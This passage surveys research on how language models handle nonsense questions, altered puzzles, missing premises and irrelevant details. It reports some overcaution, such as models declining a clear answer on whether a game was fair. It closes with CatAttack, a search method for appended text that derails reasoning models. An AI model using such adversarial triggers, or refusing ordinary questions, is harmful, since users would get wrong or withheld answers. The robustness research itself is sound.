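Orbis mainly criticizes the benchmark for mixing whether a model notices nonsense with whether it refuses to go along with it. The charts are labeled "detection rate", but the judges are instructed to give 0 to a reply that reinterprets the nonsense as a metaphor and then answers. When a question asked about the "fiduciary intensity" of each paragraph in a company resolution, Gemini 2.0 Flash replied that this "is not a standard legal term, but we can define it". It then built a scoring system around the made-up concept and received a 0, the same as a model that noticed nothing.

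The critique appeared on a personal website, not in a journal. In a companion post, *Benchmarking "Bullshit Detection"*, Orbis says it took an afternoon with Claude Code, a programming tool that runs on the models at the top of the ranking. The critique deserves some caution, but it uses the project's public data, and some of its figures can be compared with others.

Orbis searched the 3,242 failing replies for phrases such as "not a real concept" and found them in 194, or 6%. The critique also gives the rate as 4.5%, or about 146 replies, and does not explain the difference. Phrase matching is rough and can miss objections that are worded differently. A wider search that included words like "metaphor" raised the figure to 25%, but those words were about twice as common in failing replies as in successful ones, so they are a poor sign that a model has detected a problem.

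The criticism is sound in principle but makes little difference to the ranking. Orbis recalculated the scores with one point for each of the 194 replies. Google's average rose from 0.627 to 0.677 and Anthropic's from 1.352 to 1.364, which narrows the gap between them by only about a twentieth.

Orbis also argues that the grading penalizes long replies, because judges must decide whether the answer outweighs the pushback. Claude's replies averaged 1,488 characters, while those of unrelated models averaged 3,856. Where reasoning made replies longer, scores tended to fall, with a correlation of −0.379. That correlation accounts for only about 14% of the variation in the score changes, and it doesn't show that length caused the lower scores. Accepting a false premise usually means writing a full answer to it, so long replies may result from failure.

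How well Gemini 3 Pro handled the legal question depends largely on how one interprets its two replies. Orbis sees deeper understanding in the longer one, but a reply that calls the question magnificent and then answers it gives the user no reason to doubt the question.

Agreement between the judges is borderline. Orbis measured it with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Alpha was 0.664 when any two different grades counted as an equal disagreement, just under the usual minimum of 0.667 for tentative conclusions. It was 0.796 when grades further apart counted as a larger disagreement, just under the 0.800 usually required for firm conclusions. The second figure is more relevant because confusing clear pushback with a partial challenge is a smaller error than confusing it with acceptance. The project's own summary reports disagreement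 on 18.6% of replies, which fits Arena's statement that the judges agree roughly 80% of the time. Orbis's higher figure of 30% counts every reply on which the judges were not unanimous.

The Claude judge was slightly stricter with Anthropic's models than the other two judges were, so favoritism by the judges does not explain Claude's lead. The GPT judge did favor its own developer's models, by 0.261 points.

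The best defense of the grading is that what the model tells the user matters more than what it noticed. The judges are instructed to decide whether the user would "walk away still believing the nonsensical premise". Orbis accepts that this is a reasonable standard for safety. If someone asks about an invented medical concept and receives a treatment plan, a brief remark that the term is unusual may not protect them. By that standard the score is useful, though "pushback rate" would be a better name.

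A more serious limitation is that all 100 questions are nonsense, so a program that replied "That makes no sense" to everything would score 100%. In the GPT-3 experiments, the prompt that caught 14 of 15 nonsense questions also led the model to reject sensible ones. Nothing suggests that Claude rejects questions indiscriminately, but some of its lead on the benchmark could come from a greater readiness to object. Pairing each nonsense question with a sensible one in nearly the same words would settle this.

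### Questions with an impossible or missing premise

BullshitBench questions are often entirely meaningless. Other tests use clear questions that have no solution, so that people can check the flaw by logic or arithmetic. *BSBench* has 40 questions, 25 of them mathematical. One asks for a program that draws a triangle with sides of 1, 4 and 8, which is impossible because the two shorter sides could never meet. Another asks for a route from Mongolia to Kazakhstan that crosses no more than one border, although the two countries don't touch.

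All nine models, from 2024 and 2025, often failed to say clearly that the task was impossible. The prompt made this harder with its instructions to solve the task in one go, without asking for clarification, and to finish with a line that began "Final answer". A model could still have written "impossible" on that line.

A second experiment replaced the correct option in each question of a multiple-choice science test with "There is no correct answer". Scores fell by around 50% on average, even though the new option was the right response. Another version used the meaningless phrase "This is a sample answer" instead. On one of those questions, Claude 3.7 wrote that it suspected an error in the question or the options but still chose B, so the final answer alone gave no sign of the problem.

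*AbstentionBench* (2025), by Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, is a much larger study of 20 models on 20 datasets. Its questions include ones with false premises, unknown answers or missing information. Larger models were little better than smaller ones at abstaining, or declining to answer. Reasoning training reduced abstention by 24% on average, even in mathematics and science, which such training focuses on. A carefully written instruction helped but did not eliminate the problem.

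*Missing Premise exacerbates Overthinking* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested models on mathematical problems from which a necessary fact had been removed. Models without reasoning training tended to give short replies that identified the gap. Reasoning models wrote far longer replies to the incomplete problems than to complete ones. They often raised the possibility early on that something was missing, but kept looking for an interpretation that would let them answer.

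This supports part of Arena's explanation for the BullshitBench results, because here too the models used the extra effort to try to make the question answerable. It also supports Orbis's distinction between noticing a problem and saying so. However, these studies tested models from 2025 or earlier, and the 2026 BullshitBench results show that models can reason and still push back strongly.

### An invented detail in a medical case

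A user with a real problem is more likely to ask a sensible question with one false detail than a question that is complete nonsense. In 2025, Omar, Sorin and colleagues at Mount Sinai in New York tested how models handle such details, using 300 simulated patient cases. Each case included one invented laboratory test, physical sign or disease among realistic details. The researchers counted an error when the model repeated the invented detail or elaborated on it as if it were real.

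Six models made this error in 50% to 82% of cases, depending on the model and the prompt. Adding an instruction to use only clinically validated information and to acknowledge uncertainty lowered the average error rate from 66% to 44%. The error rate of GPT-4o, the best of the six, fell from 53% to 23%.

The instruction worked much as Cammarata's had for GPT-3, by making an objection one of the expected responses, but it left many errors in place. GPT-4o, a 2024 model, pushed back clearly on only 12% of BullshitBench's questions, so newer models would probably do better on these cases. The researchers also removed the randomness from the models' choice of words, which made no significant difference. The errors were therefore not just due to chance, and asking the same model again would be a poor way to catch them.

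## When a famous problem is altered, do models answer the original?

The invented patient cases were new to the models, so memorised answers could not interfere. Solutions to famous problems, by contrast, appear many times in training text, and a small edit to the problem can make those solutions wrong.

In the Linda problem from psychology, Linda is 31, single, outspoken and very bright. She studied philosophy and cared deeply about discrimination and social justice. The question is whether she is more likely to be (A) a bank teller or (B) a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement. Many people choose B because it fits the description, but the answer is A. Every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, so B can't be more probable than A.

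*Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (Malek, Ge and colleagues, 2025) alters the Linda problem by adding a sentence stating that Linda is active in the feminist movement and shortening option B to that same statement. The answer is now B, because the problem states that B is true.

OpenAI's o1, a reasoning model from 2024, answered A. Its reply identified the Linda problem, listed the two options of the "classic form", explained that adding a condition can never make an event more likely, and described why people choose the wrong option. All of this is correct for the original problem, but the reply never compared the two options in the altered question.

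Researchers usually attribute such replies to retrieval, in which the model recognises wording that resembles a known problem and reproduces the memorised answer instead of working out a new one.

### Ninety-seven puzzles made easy

The Linda puzzle is one of 97 well-known puzzles in a dataset called Unpuzzles. Malek and colleagues made a minimal edit to each puzzle that removes the difficulty, so the answer should be obvious. Four people graded the models' replies and counted the wrong ones that repeated the original puzzle's solution almost exactly, which the researchers call "delirium".

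| Model | Original puzzles | Altered puzzles | Wrong replies that repeated the original's solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 79.4% | 17.5% | 40 of 80 |
| GPT-4o | 75.3% | 19.6% | 31 of 78 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 63.9% | 27.8% | 26 of 70 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 68.0% | 34.0% | 25 of 64 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 78.4% | 38.1% | 36 of 60 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 77.3% | 48.5% | 14 of 50 |
| o1 | 86.7% | 59.8% | 22 of 39 |
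| DeepSeek R1 | 87.6% | 59.8% | no count |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 93.8% | 62.9% | 20 of 36 |
| o3 | 87.6% | 74.2% | no count |

Across the eight models for which counts are available, 45% of the wrong replies repeated the original problem's solution, and 82% included at least one assumption or step that applied only to the original problem. DeepSeek R1 and o3 often gave only a final answer, so the graders could not classify their reasoning, but their wrong answers usually matched the answer to the original problem.

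The scores don't show how often models fail on altered puzzles in general. Puzzle writers were told to check that large models got the new version wrong and to try another edit if they didn't, so the dataset consists of edits selected for causing failures. The content of the wrong replies is better evidence that models retrieve the original's solution, because mere confusion wouldn't explain why they give that solution so often.

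A model can also reach a correct answer by reusing the original problem's solution. In one puzzle, an island has 13 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon chameleons. When two of different colors meet, both turn into the third color. They can never all become the same color, and the standard proof uses remainders after division by 3. The altered version starts with 15 purple chameleons, so the purple and yellow ones can pair off and all turn maroon. o1 correctly answered that the chameleons can all become the same color, but it did so by working through the original proof and finding that the contradiction no longer appeared. It never mentioned the pairing. Gemini 1.5 Pro went through a similar argument, made mistakes, and gave the original puzzle's answer, "no".

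### The same logic in a different setting

A wrong answer could still mean that the altered puzzle was too hard for the model. To check this, Malek and colleagues rewrote 64 altered puzzles that had simple answers, keeping the logic but changing the setting. The chameleons became football fans, of whom 31 support Spurs, 31 support Arsenal and 49 support Chelsea. When fans of two different teams meet, both switch to the third. The solution is still to pair off the two equal groups.

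Rewriting the altered puzzles to remove the familiar wording improved the scores of all nine models tested, by between 5 and 19 percentage points. GPT-4o rose from 33% to 52%, Gemini 2.0 Flash from 53% to 70%, and o3 from 75% to 80%. The rewritten puzzles take the same reasoning, which suggests that the familiar wording caused some of the errors.

With the new setting, o1 recovered only 9 of the 27 percentage points it had lost when the puzzles were altered. It scored 77% on the originals of these puzzles, 50% on the altered versions and 59% on the rewritten ones. It may have recognized some puzzles despite the new setting, or found some of the "obvious" versions hard for other reasons.

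The comparison also favors the rewritten versions because the researchers kept one only if the model that wrote it, either o1 or a Gemini Flash model, could also solve it. Other models also improved, but the filter may have removed wording that would have confused them too.

### When a disguise lowers accuracy

If models retrieve memorised answers, hiding a problem's resemblance to the original should instead make them do worse when the memorised answer is still correct. Avena, Bet and Busoni (2026) tested this in *How Reliable Are LLMs When It Comes to Playing Dice?* by retelling classic probability paradoxes as new stories with the same structure. They used models from eight developers, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1, with and without a reasoning mode, and asked each question four times.

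The models were almost perfect on the classic versions, except for Simpson's paradox. On the disguised versions, their performance fell by more than 20% on average. Models without a reasoning mode generally did worst.

Disguising the problem raised accuracy in one study and lowered it in the other. If the new stories had only made the problems easier or harder to follow, accuracy should have moved in the same direction both times. Retrieval accounts for both results, because losing access to a memorised answer helps when that answer is wrong and hurts when it is right. The 20% drop is only a rough measure of this effect. Some of the stronger models still recognized the source problem, which would make the drop too small, but an unfamiliar story may also be harder to understand, which would make it too large.

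One of the disguised problems also reverses the answer. In the original Monty Hall problem, a contestant chooses one of three doors, one of which hides a car. The host, who knows where the car is, opens another door to reveal a goat and offers the contestant the chance to switch to the remaining door. The first choice has a 1/3 chance of being right, so switching wins with probability 2/3.

In Avena and colleagues' version, the doors hide a car and two sheep, and the contestant wants one particular sheep, the "golden sheep", for which a billionaire will pay a great deal. The host can't tell the sheep apart. After the contestant chooses, the host opens a random door from those that hide a sheep and that the contestant did not choose. It turns out to be the ordinary sheep. There are three equally likely starting points:

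- The contestant chose the golden sheep. The host can only reveal the ordinary one, so this case contributes 1/3.
- The contestant chose the car. The host reveals the ordinary sheep half the time, so this case contributes 1/3 × 1/2 = 1/6.
- The contestant chose the ordinary sheep. The host can't reveal it, so this case contributes 0.

The chance that the contestant already has the golden sheep is therefore 1/3 divided by (1/3 + 1/6), which is 2/3, so the right choice is to stay. Several models answered "switch". On its own, this is weaker evidence than o1's reply about Linda, because the question offered only three options (switch, don't switch, or no difference) and a model that miscalculated could also have picked "switch".

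### 149 variants of 25 puzzles

In *PHANTOM RECALL*, Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues (2025) tested eleven models on 25 puzzles and several variants of each, 149 in all. They use "phantom recall" to mean confidently reproducing a memorised solution that no longer fits. The leading models were nearly perfect on the originals. On the variants, o3 scored 60%, Gemini 2.5 Pro 58%, Claude Sonnet 4 54%, Gemini 2.5 Flash 48%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 46% and GPT-4o 30%. Five smaller open models scored between 22% and 50%.

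Mukhopadhyay and colleagues state that the models did significantly worse than people, but they report no scores for people solving the puzzles. The bars labeled "Human" in their chart show how human graders marked the models' answers.

Its automatic grading is good enough for the scores but less so for the error analysis. The program that marked final answers agreed with human graders about 96% of the time. A second program, which sorted individual reasoning steps into types of error, agreed with people only 71% of the time. The graders and the first program both compared answers with the official one, so their agreement does not show that the official answer is the only reasonable one.

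### Are the altered versions ambiguous?

Some official answers are debatable, so a model that gives a different reasonable answer is not necessarily recalling the original puzzle's solution. In one variant, a dog crosses a river in heavy rain without getting "a single fur wet" and without using the bridge. The official answer is that the dog is bald. The researchers accept that the usual solution, a frozen river, is also plausible, but models get no credit for it. They revised puzzles when a model found a valid answer they had not intended, and rewrote 43 open-ended variants to narrow the possible answers. The dog puzzle became a choice between a frozen river and a bald dog, and its answer is still debatable.

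Unpuzzles has doubtful cases too. One is the question of how many socks a man must take from a dark drawer of blue, black and red socks "to have one sock for each foot". The official answer is two. o1 answered four, the number that guarantees a matching pair, which most people would want.

Ambiguity in an altered puzzle can make a model's score misleading even when it doesn't explain the model's answer. In an old riddle, a condemned man must choose between three rooms that seem deadly. The safe one contains lions that haven't eaten for three years, so they must be dead. A variant changes three years to three days. Its official answer is the room with raging fires, apparently because they burn in a fireplace, and a reader could easily object to that. But GPT, Gemini and Claude models all chose the lions, saying that after three days without food the lions would be dead or too weak to be dangerous.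 This is the original riddle's reasoning, which is false for three days.

Other altered problems are unambiguous. In one from Unpuzzles, four people with supplies want to cross a river in a boat that carries 300 kg. The boat in the original problem carries only 100 kg, so they need several trips. Claude 3.5 Sonnet correctly added up the load to 290 kg and noted that this was within the limit. It then wrote that they couldn't all go at once "because the boat can only carry 300kg", and planned five crossings.

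### Does the model assume a typing error?

A model may also treat the change as a user's typo and answer the original puzzle, as one did with a puzzle about three ants at the corners of a triangle. In the original, each ant picks a random direction, and the chance of a collision is 3/4. In the variant, they all "randomly pick the clockwise direction", so the chance is zero. The model wrote that it was interpreting the phrase as "randomly pick a direction", and answered 3/4. The correction is understandable, since nobody can randomly pick a direction that is already fixed.

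*Reasoning Model is Stubborn* describes a model that was told a puzzle was "not a Tower of Hanoi problem" but treated the statement as a typo and solved the Tower of Hanoi puzzle anyway.

*Recitation over Reasoning* (Yan, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 158 pairs of simple problems in Chinese, each with an original and an altered version. In one original, two cars start 300 km apart and drive towards each other, and the question is when they will meet. In the altered version, they drive away from each other and never meet. Average accuracy across the models was 52 percentage points lower on the altered problems. To test how much of this gap came from models assuming that the altered problems contained mistakes, the researchers added an instruction saying that the problems were correct and should be taken literally. The gap shrank only to 47 points.

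The instruction helped some models more than others. It raised o1's score on the altered problems from 30% to 41%, but DeepSeek R1's only from 23% to 26%. It also made some models too strict about ordinary wording. When asked if a game was fair, they questioned the definition of fairness and declined to give a clear answer.

Expectations mattered more for the 32 altered problems with no solution. GPT-4.5 recognized 13% of these as unsolvable, and 58% when given the instruction and one example of another unsolvable problem. DeepSeek R1 improved only from 3% to 11%. An instruction may not fully remove a model's suspicion of an error, so these tests can't show exactly how many wrong answers that suspicion causes. But they make it unlikely that suspicion is the main cause for most of the models.

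*Reasoning Model is Stubborn* adds evidence that models often include the altered condition in their early reasoning but later abandon it. The researchers had another model check whether the first 15 paragraphs of the reasoning reflected the problem's conditions. On altered puzzles, Alibaba's Qwen3-235B passed this check 97% of the time in reasoning mode but answered correctly only 38% of the time. With reasoning mode off, it passed 86% of the time and answered correctly 65% of the time. Claude 3.7 Sonnet also did worse with reasoning mode on (53%) than off (73%), while Gemini 2.5 Flash scored about 66% either way.

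This seems to conflict with Mukhopadhyay and colleagues' finding that the models they class as "thinking" did better than the others. But they compared different models, such as o3 and GPT-4o, which differ in more than their reasoning. Switching reasoning mode on and off in a single model is a cleaner test, and it indicates that long reasoning can lead a model back to the familiar solution.

*Reasoning Model is Stubborn* shows that cutting the reasoning short is a poor remedy. When the researchers made the smaller Qwen3-32B answer early, its accuracy on altered competition problems rose from 30% to 51%, but its accuracy on the originals fell from 73% to 29%.

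Retrieval could mean recalling a particular published answer or completing a more general pattern. *Load-Bearing Context* (2026), a study of edited puzzles from the UK Linguistics Olympiad, finds replies that contradict the edited text but cannot determine whether recall or pattern completion produced them. For riddles, there is direct evidence of recall. In Fascendini and colleagues' memorisation test, models reproduced up to 43% of the originals nearly word for word.

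### A medical exam without its usual answers

Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, looked for the same weakness in medicine. They took 100 multiple-choice questions from a standard medical test and replaced the correct option with "None of the other answers". A clinician confirmed that this was now the right choice for 68 of the questions. Bedi and colleagues argue that the medical reasoning is unchanged, so a model that reasons should score the same on both versions.

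| Model | Original questions | With the correct option replaced | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 92.6% | 83.8% | 8.8 |
| o3-mini | 95.6% | 79.4% | 16.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 88.2% | 61.8% | 26.5 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 92.6% | 58.8% | 33.8 |
| GPT-4o | 85.3% | 48.5% | 36.8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 80.9% | 42.6% | 38.2 |

The scores of the two reasoning models, DeepSeek R1 and o3-mini, fell the least. The article's text gives GPT-4o's drop as 18 questions, but its table shows a drop of 25, from 58 correct answers to 33. Scimex's press summary, *AI may be good at parroting medical answers*, repeats the figure of 18 for ChatGPT.

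The drops are weaker evidence for retrieval than the puzzle results are, because the replacement changes the task. On an ordinary question, a model only has to find the best option, but to choose "None of the other answers" it has to rule out every other option.

Models may also avoid "None of the above" options in general. In *CLEAR*, Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026) removed the correct answer from medical questions and tested 17 models. On difficult real cases, GPT-5.2 chose "None of the above" about half the time, and several models, including all four versions of Gemma 3, chose it less often than random guessing would. That reluctance would lower a model's score even on questions it had never seen. A fairer test of retrieval would also include unaltered questions in which "None of the other answers" is one of the wrong options.

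### Newer models

Newer models handle altered puzzles better. On Unpuzzles, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, the newest OpenAI and Google models tested, did best. GPT-5.4 with reasoning mode scored 84% on Avena and colleagues' 20 counterintuitive probability problems, which include disguised classics. But the average over all 16 combinations of model and setting was 59%, compared with 96% on 50 textbook exercises, so the weakness was still common in the first half of 2026.

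None of these studies covers models released since September 2026, and there is no published list of the variants those models solve. Rerunning the old tests would not fully answer the question, because Malek and colleagues put their dataset online in 2025 and a newer model may have memorised the altered puzzles along with the originals. A fair test would need newly altered puzzles.

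## Why do irrelevant details change the answer?

Irrelevant additions, such as the age of Albert's sister in the pizza problem, have often changed models' answers. The size of the effect depends heavily on the model and on how irrelevant the addition really is.

### Distracting sentences in reading tests

The sentence about Jeff Dean and the "Champ Bowl" came from a mostly automatic procedure that Jia and Liang applied to 1,000 questions about Wikipedia paragraphs:

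1. Change key words in the question. "What ABC division handles domestic television distribution?" becomes "What NBC division handles foreign television distribution?"
2. Choose a fake answer of the same type as the real one, such as "Central Park".
3. Turn the two into a statement: "The NBC division of Central Park handles foreign television distribution."
4. Pay crowd workers to correct the grammar and reject any sentence that contradicts the real answer.

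For each question, the researchers added whichever approved sentence hurt the model most. The average score of 16 models fell from 75.4 to 36.4 out of 100. When any of four of these models went from a correct answer to a wrong one, it took the new answer from the added sentence 96.6% of the time. People's scores fell only from 92.6 to 89.2 when they saw a randomly chosen approved sentence, so the additions had not made the questions unanswerable.

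Retraining one model on similar sentences raised its score on the altered paragraphs from 34.8 to 70.4. But when Jia and Liang moved the added sentence from the end of the paragraph to the beginning and used different fake answers, the retrained model scored 39.2, hardly better than before retraining. It had apparently still relied on surface features, learning to ignore the last sentence and reject the usual fake answers.

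### An extra sentence in an arithmetic problem

Shi, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context*, brought the method to arithmetic. They started with 100 problems from GSM8K, a popular collection of more than 8,000 school word problems, and added one sentence to each from a set of templates. In one problem, Jessica is six years older than Claire, and Claire will be 20 in two years, so Jessica is 24. The added sentence states that twenty years ago Claire's father was three times Jessica's age. (This would make him 14 when Claire was born, but it doesn't affect Jessica's age.)

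Codex, an OpenAI model of the time, solved 95% of the original problems and 72.4% of the versions with an extra sentence. It solved only 6% of the problems consistently, meaning with every added sentence the researchers tried.

The added sentences lowered accuracy more when they resembled the rest of the problem. Accuracy was 63.1% with sentences on the same topic and 80.7% with sentences on another topic, such as someone's shoe size. Mentioning a relative or neighbor of a character in the problem also lowered accuracy more than mentioning a stranger. It mattered less whether the new number was similar in size to the others.

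The model sometimes got the answer wrong without using the irrelevant number in its calculation. In one problem, Maria buys an $8 bar of soap that lasts two months, so a year's supply costs $48. After the researchers added that her neighbor buys shampoo every 10 months, the model multiplied $8 by 12 and answered $96, as if each bar lasted one month.

Shi and colleagues tried several remedies:

- Telling the model to "feel free to ignore irrelevant information" raised accuracy from 72.4% to 77.8%.
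- Showing it a solved example that contained an irrelevant sentence raised accuracy to 76.8%.
- Generating 20 answers and taking the most common one raised accuracy to 88.1%.

At least one of the 20 answers was correct for 99.7% of the problems. The extra sentence therefore made wrong answers more likely but rarely prevented the model from ever producing a correct one. Even the best combination of methods solved only 45% of the problems consistently.

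In *Iterative LLM-Based Generation and Refinement of Distracting Conditions in Math Word Problems* (2025), Yang, Li and colleagues consider such additions too easy to spot. A reader can dismiss Claire's father at once because he appears nowhere else in the problem. The researchers prefer to add details about things already in the story. For example, they add to the problem about Albert's pizzas that a medium pizza has 12 slices, although he buys only large and small ones.

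### The kiwi problem

The best-known test of irrelevant details is Apple's *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024), which turned 100 GSM8K problems into templates by replacing names and numbers with variables. Each template had rules to keep the answer sensible, such as requiring a whole number. The researchers generated 50 versions of each problem, or 5,000 questions in all.

Each question in a second set, called NoOp (short for "no operation"), has an added clause that seems relevant but requires no calculation. In one question, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday and 58 on Saturday. On Sunday he picks double Friday's number, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The correct total is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190 kiwis. OpenAI's o1-mini and Meta's Llama 3 8B both subtracted the five small ones and answered 185.

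The table gives the percentage of correct answers for a selection of the 25 models.

| Model | 100 original problems | New names and numbers | With an irrelevant clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 96.0 | 92.7 | 77.4 |
| o1-mini | 93.0 | 94.5 | 66.0 |
| GPT-4o | 95.0 | 94.9 | 63.1 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 95.0 | 91.7 | 54.1 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 92.0 | 88.3 | 30.0 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 87.0 | 79.1 | 22.3 |
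| Phi-3-mini | 85.0 | 80.7 | 18.0 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 74.0 | 74.6 | 18.6 |

Mirzadeh and colleagues suggest that models turn statements into operations without understanding them, for instance by treating any mention of a discount as a multiplication. They also suggest that this happens because the problems in training data contained only the information needed to solve them. A model trained on such problems would learn the surface pattern that every number belongs in the calculation, which works well until a problem includes an irrelevant number.

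Solved examples had helped Codex, but they did not help Llama 3 8B. It did no better after seeing eight solved versions of the same question without the extra clause, or eight other questions whose solutions ignored an irrelevant clause. Mirzadeh and colleagues conclude that the models imitate reasoning steps from their training data and are not capable of genuine logical reasoning.

### How much of the drop is chance?

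That conclusion rests partly on the questions with new names and numbers. Phi-3.5-mini, a small Microsoft model, scored about 15 points higher on its best of the 50 sets than on its worst. Most models also scored lower on the new versions than on the originals. ICLR Blogposts' *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* examines how much of the variation and the drop chance alone would produce.

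If a model answers each of *N* questions correctly with probability *p*, independently of the others, the standard deviation of its number of correct answers is √(*N* × *p* × (1 − *p*)). Phi-3.5-mini averaged 82.1% on sets of 100 questions, so its expected standard deviation is √(100 × 0.821 × 0.179), or about 3.8 points. The measured figure was 3.4. For Gemma 2 9B, the formula gives 4.1 and the measured figure was 3.0. The scores varied no more than expected by chance, so the variation is not evidence of poor reasoning.

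The lower average on the new versions is also less impressive than it looks. The critique on ICLR Blogposts analyzes each of the 25 models separately and finds that three did significantly worse, one did significantly better, and 21 showed no clear difference. Some of these four significant results are doubtful. The model that improved was the basic version of Llama 3 8B, but Mirzadeh and colleagues' table gives it exactly the same average and standard deviation on the new questions as the Instruct version. The basic and chat versions of Gemma 7B also share their figures. Different models are unlikely to match so exactly, so a copying error seems more probable.

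Mirzadeh and colleagues reply that the critics have the wrong idea of reasoning. They argue that someone who truly understands a problem should solve it every time, whatever the characters are called, and Gemma 2 9B sometimes failed after only the names had changed. They concede that their results are not statistically significant under the critics' assumptions. Their argument is strongest for changed names, which don't make the arithmetic harder. But they treat every mistake as a failure of understanding, and people who understand a problem also make occasional mistakes.

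Changing the numbers can make the sums harder. One template is based on a question about 62 toys but only generates totals between 100 and 500. The critique estimates that larger numbers in this template would lower Phi-3.5-mini's chance of getting all three sums right from 86.6% to 82.1%. That 4.5-point loss is close to the model's overall drop of 5.9 points. For Llama 3 8B, the estimated loss is only 0.8 points. Mirzadeh and colleagues had found that Gemma 2 9B's arithmetic was almost perfect on numbers of this size, so larger numbers can't explain every model's drop.

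Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, reran 20 of the open models with a method that allows for some questions being harder than others. Only eight showed a significant change. The new questions contained larger numbers overall, and four of the eight changes were no longer significant after accounting for this. When Phi-2 wrote a short program to do the arithmetic, its performance no longer dropped. For Gemma 2 9B and the mathematics model Mathstral, Długosz and colleagues found no explanation except reliance on learned patterns.

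The criticism undermines most of the evidence from changing names and numbers, leaving only modest drops in some small models. It doesn't weaken the NoOp result. The critique on ICLR Blogposts also tested the NoOp questions and found that every model did significantly worse on them. Larger numbers can't be the reason, because the NoOp questions use the same templates. Changing the names and numbers barely lowered GPT-4o's score, but adding an irrelevant clause lowered it by 32 points.

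### Are the added clauses really irrelevant?

A more serious challenge to NoOp is that some of its supposedly irrelevant clauses may be relevant. The LessWrong post *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* repeated the test in March 2026 with GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Apple had not released the NoOp questions, so Claude Opus 4.6 wrote new clauses modeled on the three published examples. On the 945 usable questions, the drop in accuracy was almost the same as in the original study.

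GPT-5.5 then judged whether each clause was truly irrelevant, and only 117 questions passed. On those, adding the clause lowered the models' scores by 0 to 2 points, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. The version of GPT-4o tested was the one current when Apple's paper appeared, so its drop disappeared because the questions were different, not because the model had improved.

According to the post, the models reasonably guessed that the extra information was there for a purpose, an argument that also applies to human readers. Some of the rejected clauses support this. In one, a review had changed three of a basketball player's baskets from three points to two, which plausibly lowers his total.

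Other rejected clauses are much less ambiguous. In one, the items were on sale for €12 each "last month", and in another, the same bags held 8 kg "last season". A careful reader would use the current price and weight. Yet the filter kept a clause about unpaid days off in an earlier month. It seems to have removed tempting clauses along with ambiguous ones, so the 117 remaining questions may be unusually easy. They are also too few to rule out a drop of three or four points. A second model with a looser standard kept 36% of the questions instead of 12%, but the drops were still indistinguishable from zero.

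Some of the errors in Apple's published examples can't be blamed on ambiguous wording. One question asks how much Liam should pay "now" for school supplies and mentions that prices were 10% lower last year. The listed prices total $291, but o1-preview subtracted 10% and answered $261.90, which is what he would have paid last year. The kiwi clause is more debatable, but the question asks how many kiwis Oliver has, and that includes the small ones.

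The NoOp figures therefore overstate how often models fail to recognize irrelevant information, by an amount that nobody can calculate without the original questions.

### Small models and strong ones

In *Numerical Sensitivity and Robustness*, Sun, Dai and colleagues (2025) added irrelevant sentences to math problems. For example, they added either "He keeps running to exercise" or "He runs 60 meters each sprint" to a question about the profit on a renovated house. Most models did about as well with one number-free sentence as with none. Sentences containing numbers hurt performance more, as the table shows for GSM8K. The last column shows results for problems with twice as many added sentences as original ones.

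| Model | No addition | One sentence with a number | Twice as many added as original sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 97.4% | 95.7% | 93.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97.2% | 95.2% | 94.1% |
| GPT-4o | 96.3% | 94.3% | 92.2% |
| Qwen2.5-Math 7B | 94.1% | 84.5% | 67.3% |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 70.0% | 61.6% | 48.3% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 63.5% | 47.5% | 12.0% |

Adding one irrelevant sentence lowered the commercial models' scores by about 2 points and the small open models' scores by between 6 and 16. On problems from AIME, a difficult American mathematics competition, o3's score fell from 88.7% to 87.3% with one added sentence and to 80.7% with the most additions.

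Even the 2 points may be slightly too high, because Sun and colleagues took the sentences with numbers from other GSM8K problems. A borrowed sentence about what "he" bought or spent can seem to refer to the person in the new problem, and may then change the correct answer.

The sentence about 60-meter sprints caused more errors than the one about exercise, so a change of subject alone doesn't explain the effect. The number made the difference, which fits the idea that models have learned to use every number they are given. A number can also mislead when it does belong to the question, as the distance to the car wash does.

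Newer open models are still sensitive to irrelevant numbers in at least one setting. In *When Correct Demonstrations Hurt*, Qiu, Peng and colleagues (2026) added irrelevant numbers to the solved examples before a question and left the question itself unchanged. One example about counting marbles also said that the marbles weighed 50 kg. The solutions remained correct and ignored the weights, but the examples could still lower accuracy on ordinary questions. The models tested included Qwen 3.5 and Gemma 4, and accuracy fell most in smaller models and on harder tasks.

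Shi and colleagues found instead that such examples helped, but their main test questions also contained irrelevant sentences, while Qiu and colleagues' questions did not. In both studies, the examples appear to have primed the model for a particular sort of problem.

The best available estimate is that one clearly irrelevant sentence in a school arithmetic problem lowers strong models' scores by about 2 points or less. This estimate is based on o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and the two Claude models, and there are no comparable figures for the leading models of late 2026.

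### A sentence about cats

Those estimates are for ordinary additions, but a deliberate search can find more harmful ones. In *Cats Confuse Reasoning LLM*, Rajeev, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2025) used a method they called CatAttack to look for short texts that would mislead a reasoning model on any mathematical problem.

Running the search on a reasoning model would have been slow and expensive, so the researchers used a cheaper model, DeepSeek V3. One program proposed text to add to a problem, V3 answered the altered problem, and another program checked whether the answer was now wrong. If it wasn't, the search tried again with revised text. The search found 574 successful attacks on V3, and 114 of them (about a fifth) also worked on DeepSeek R1, a stronger reasoning model.

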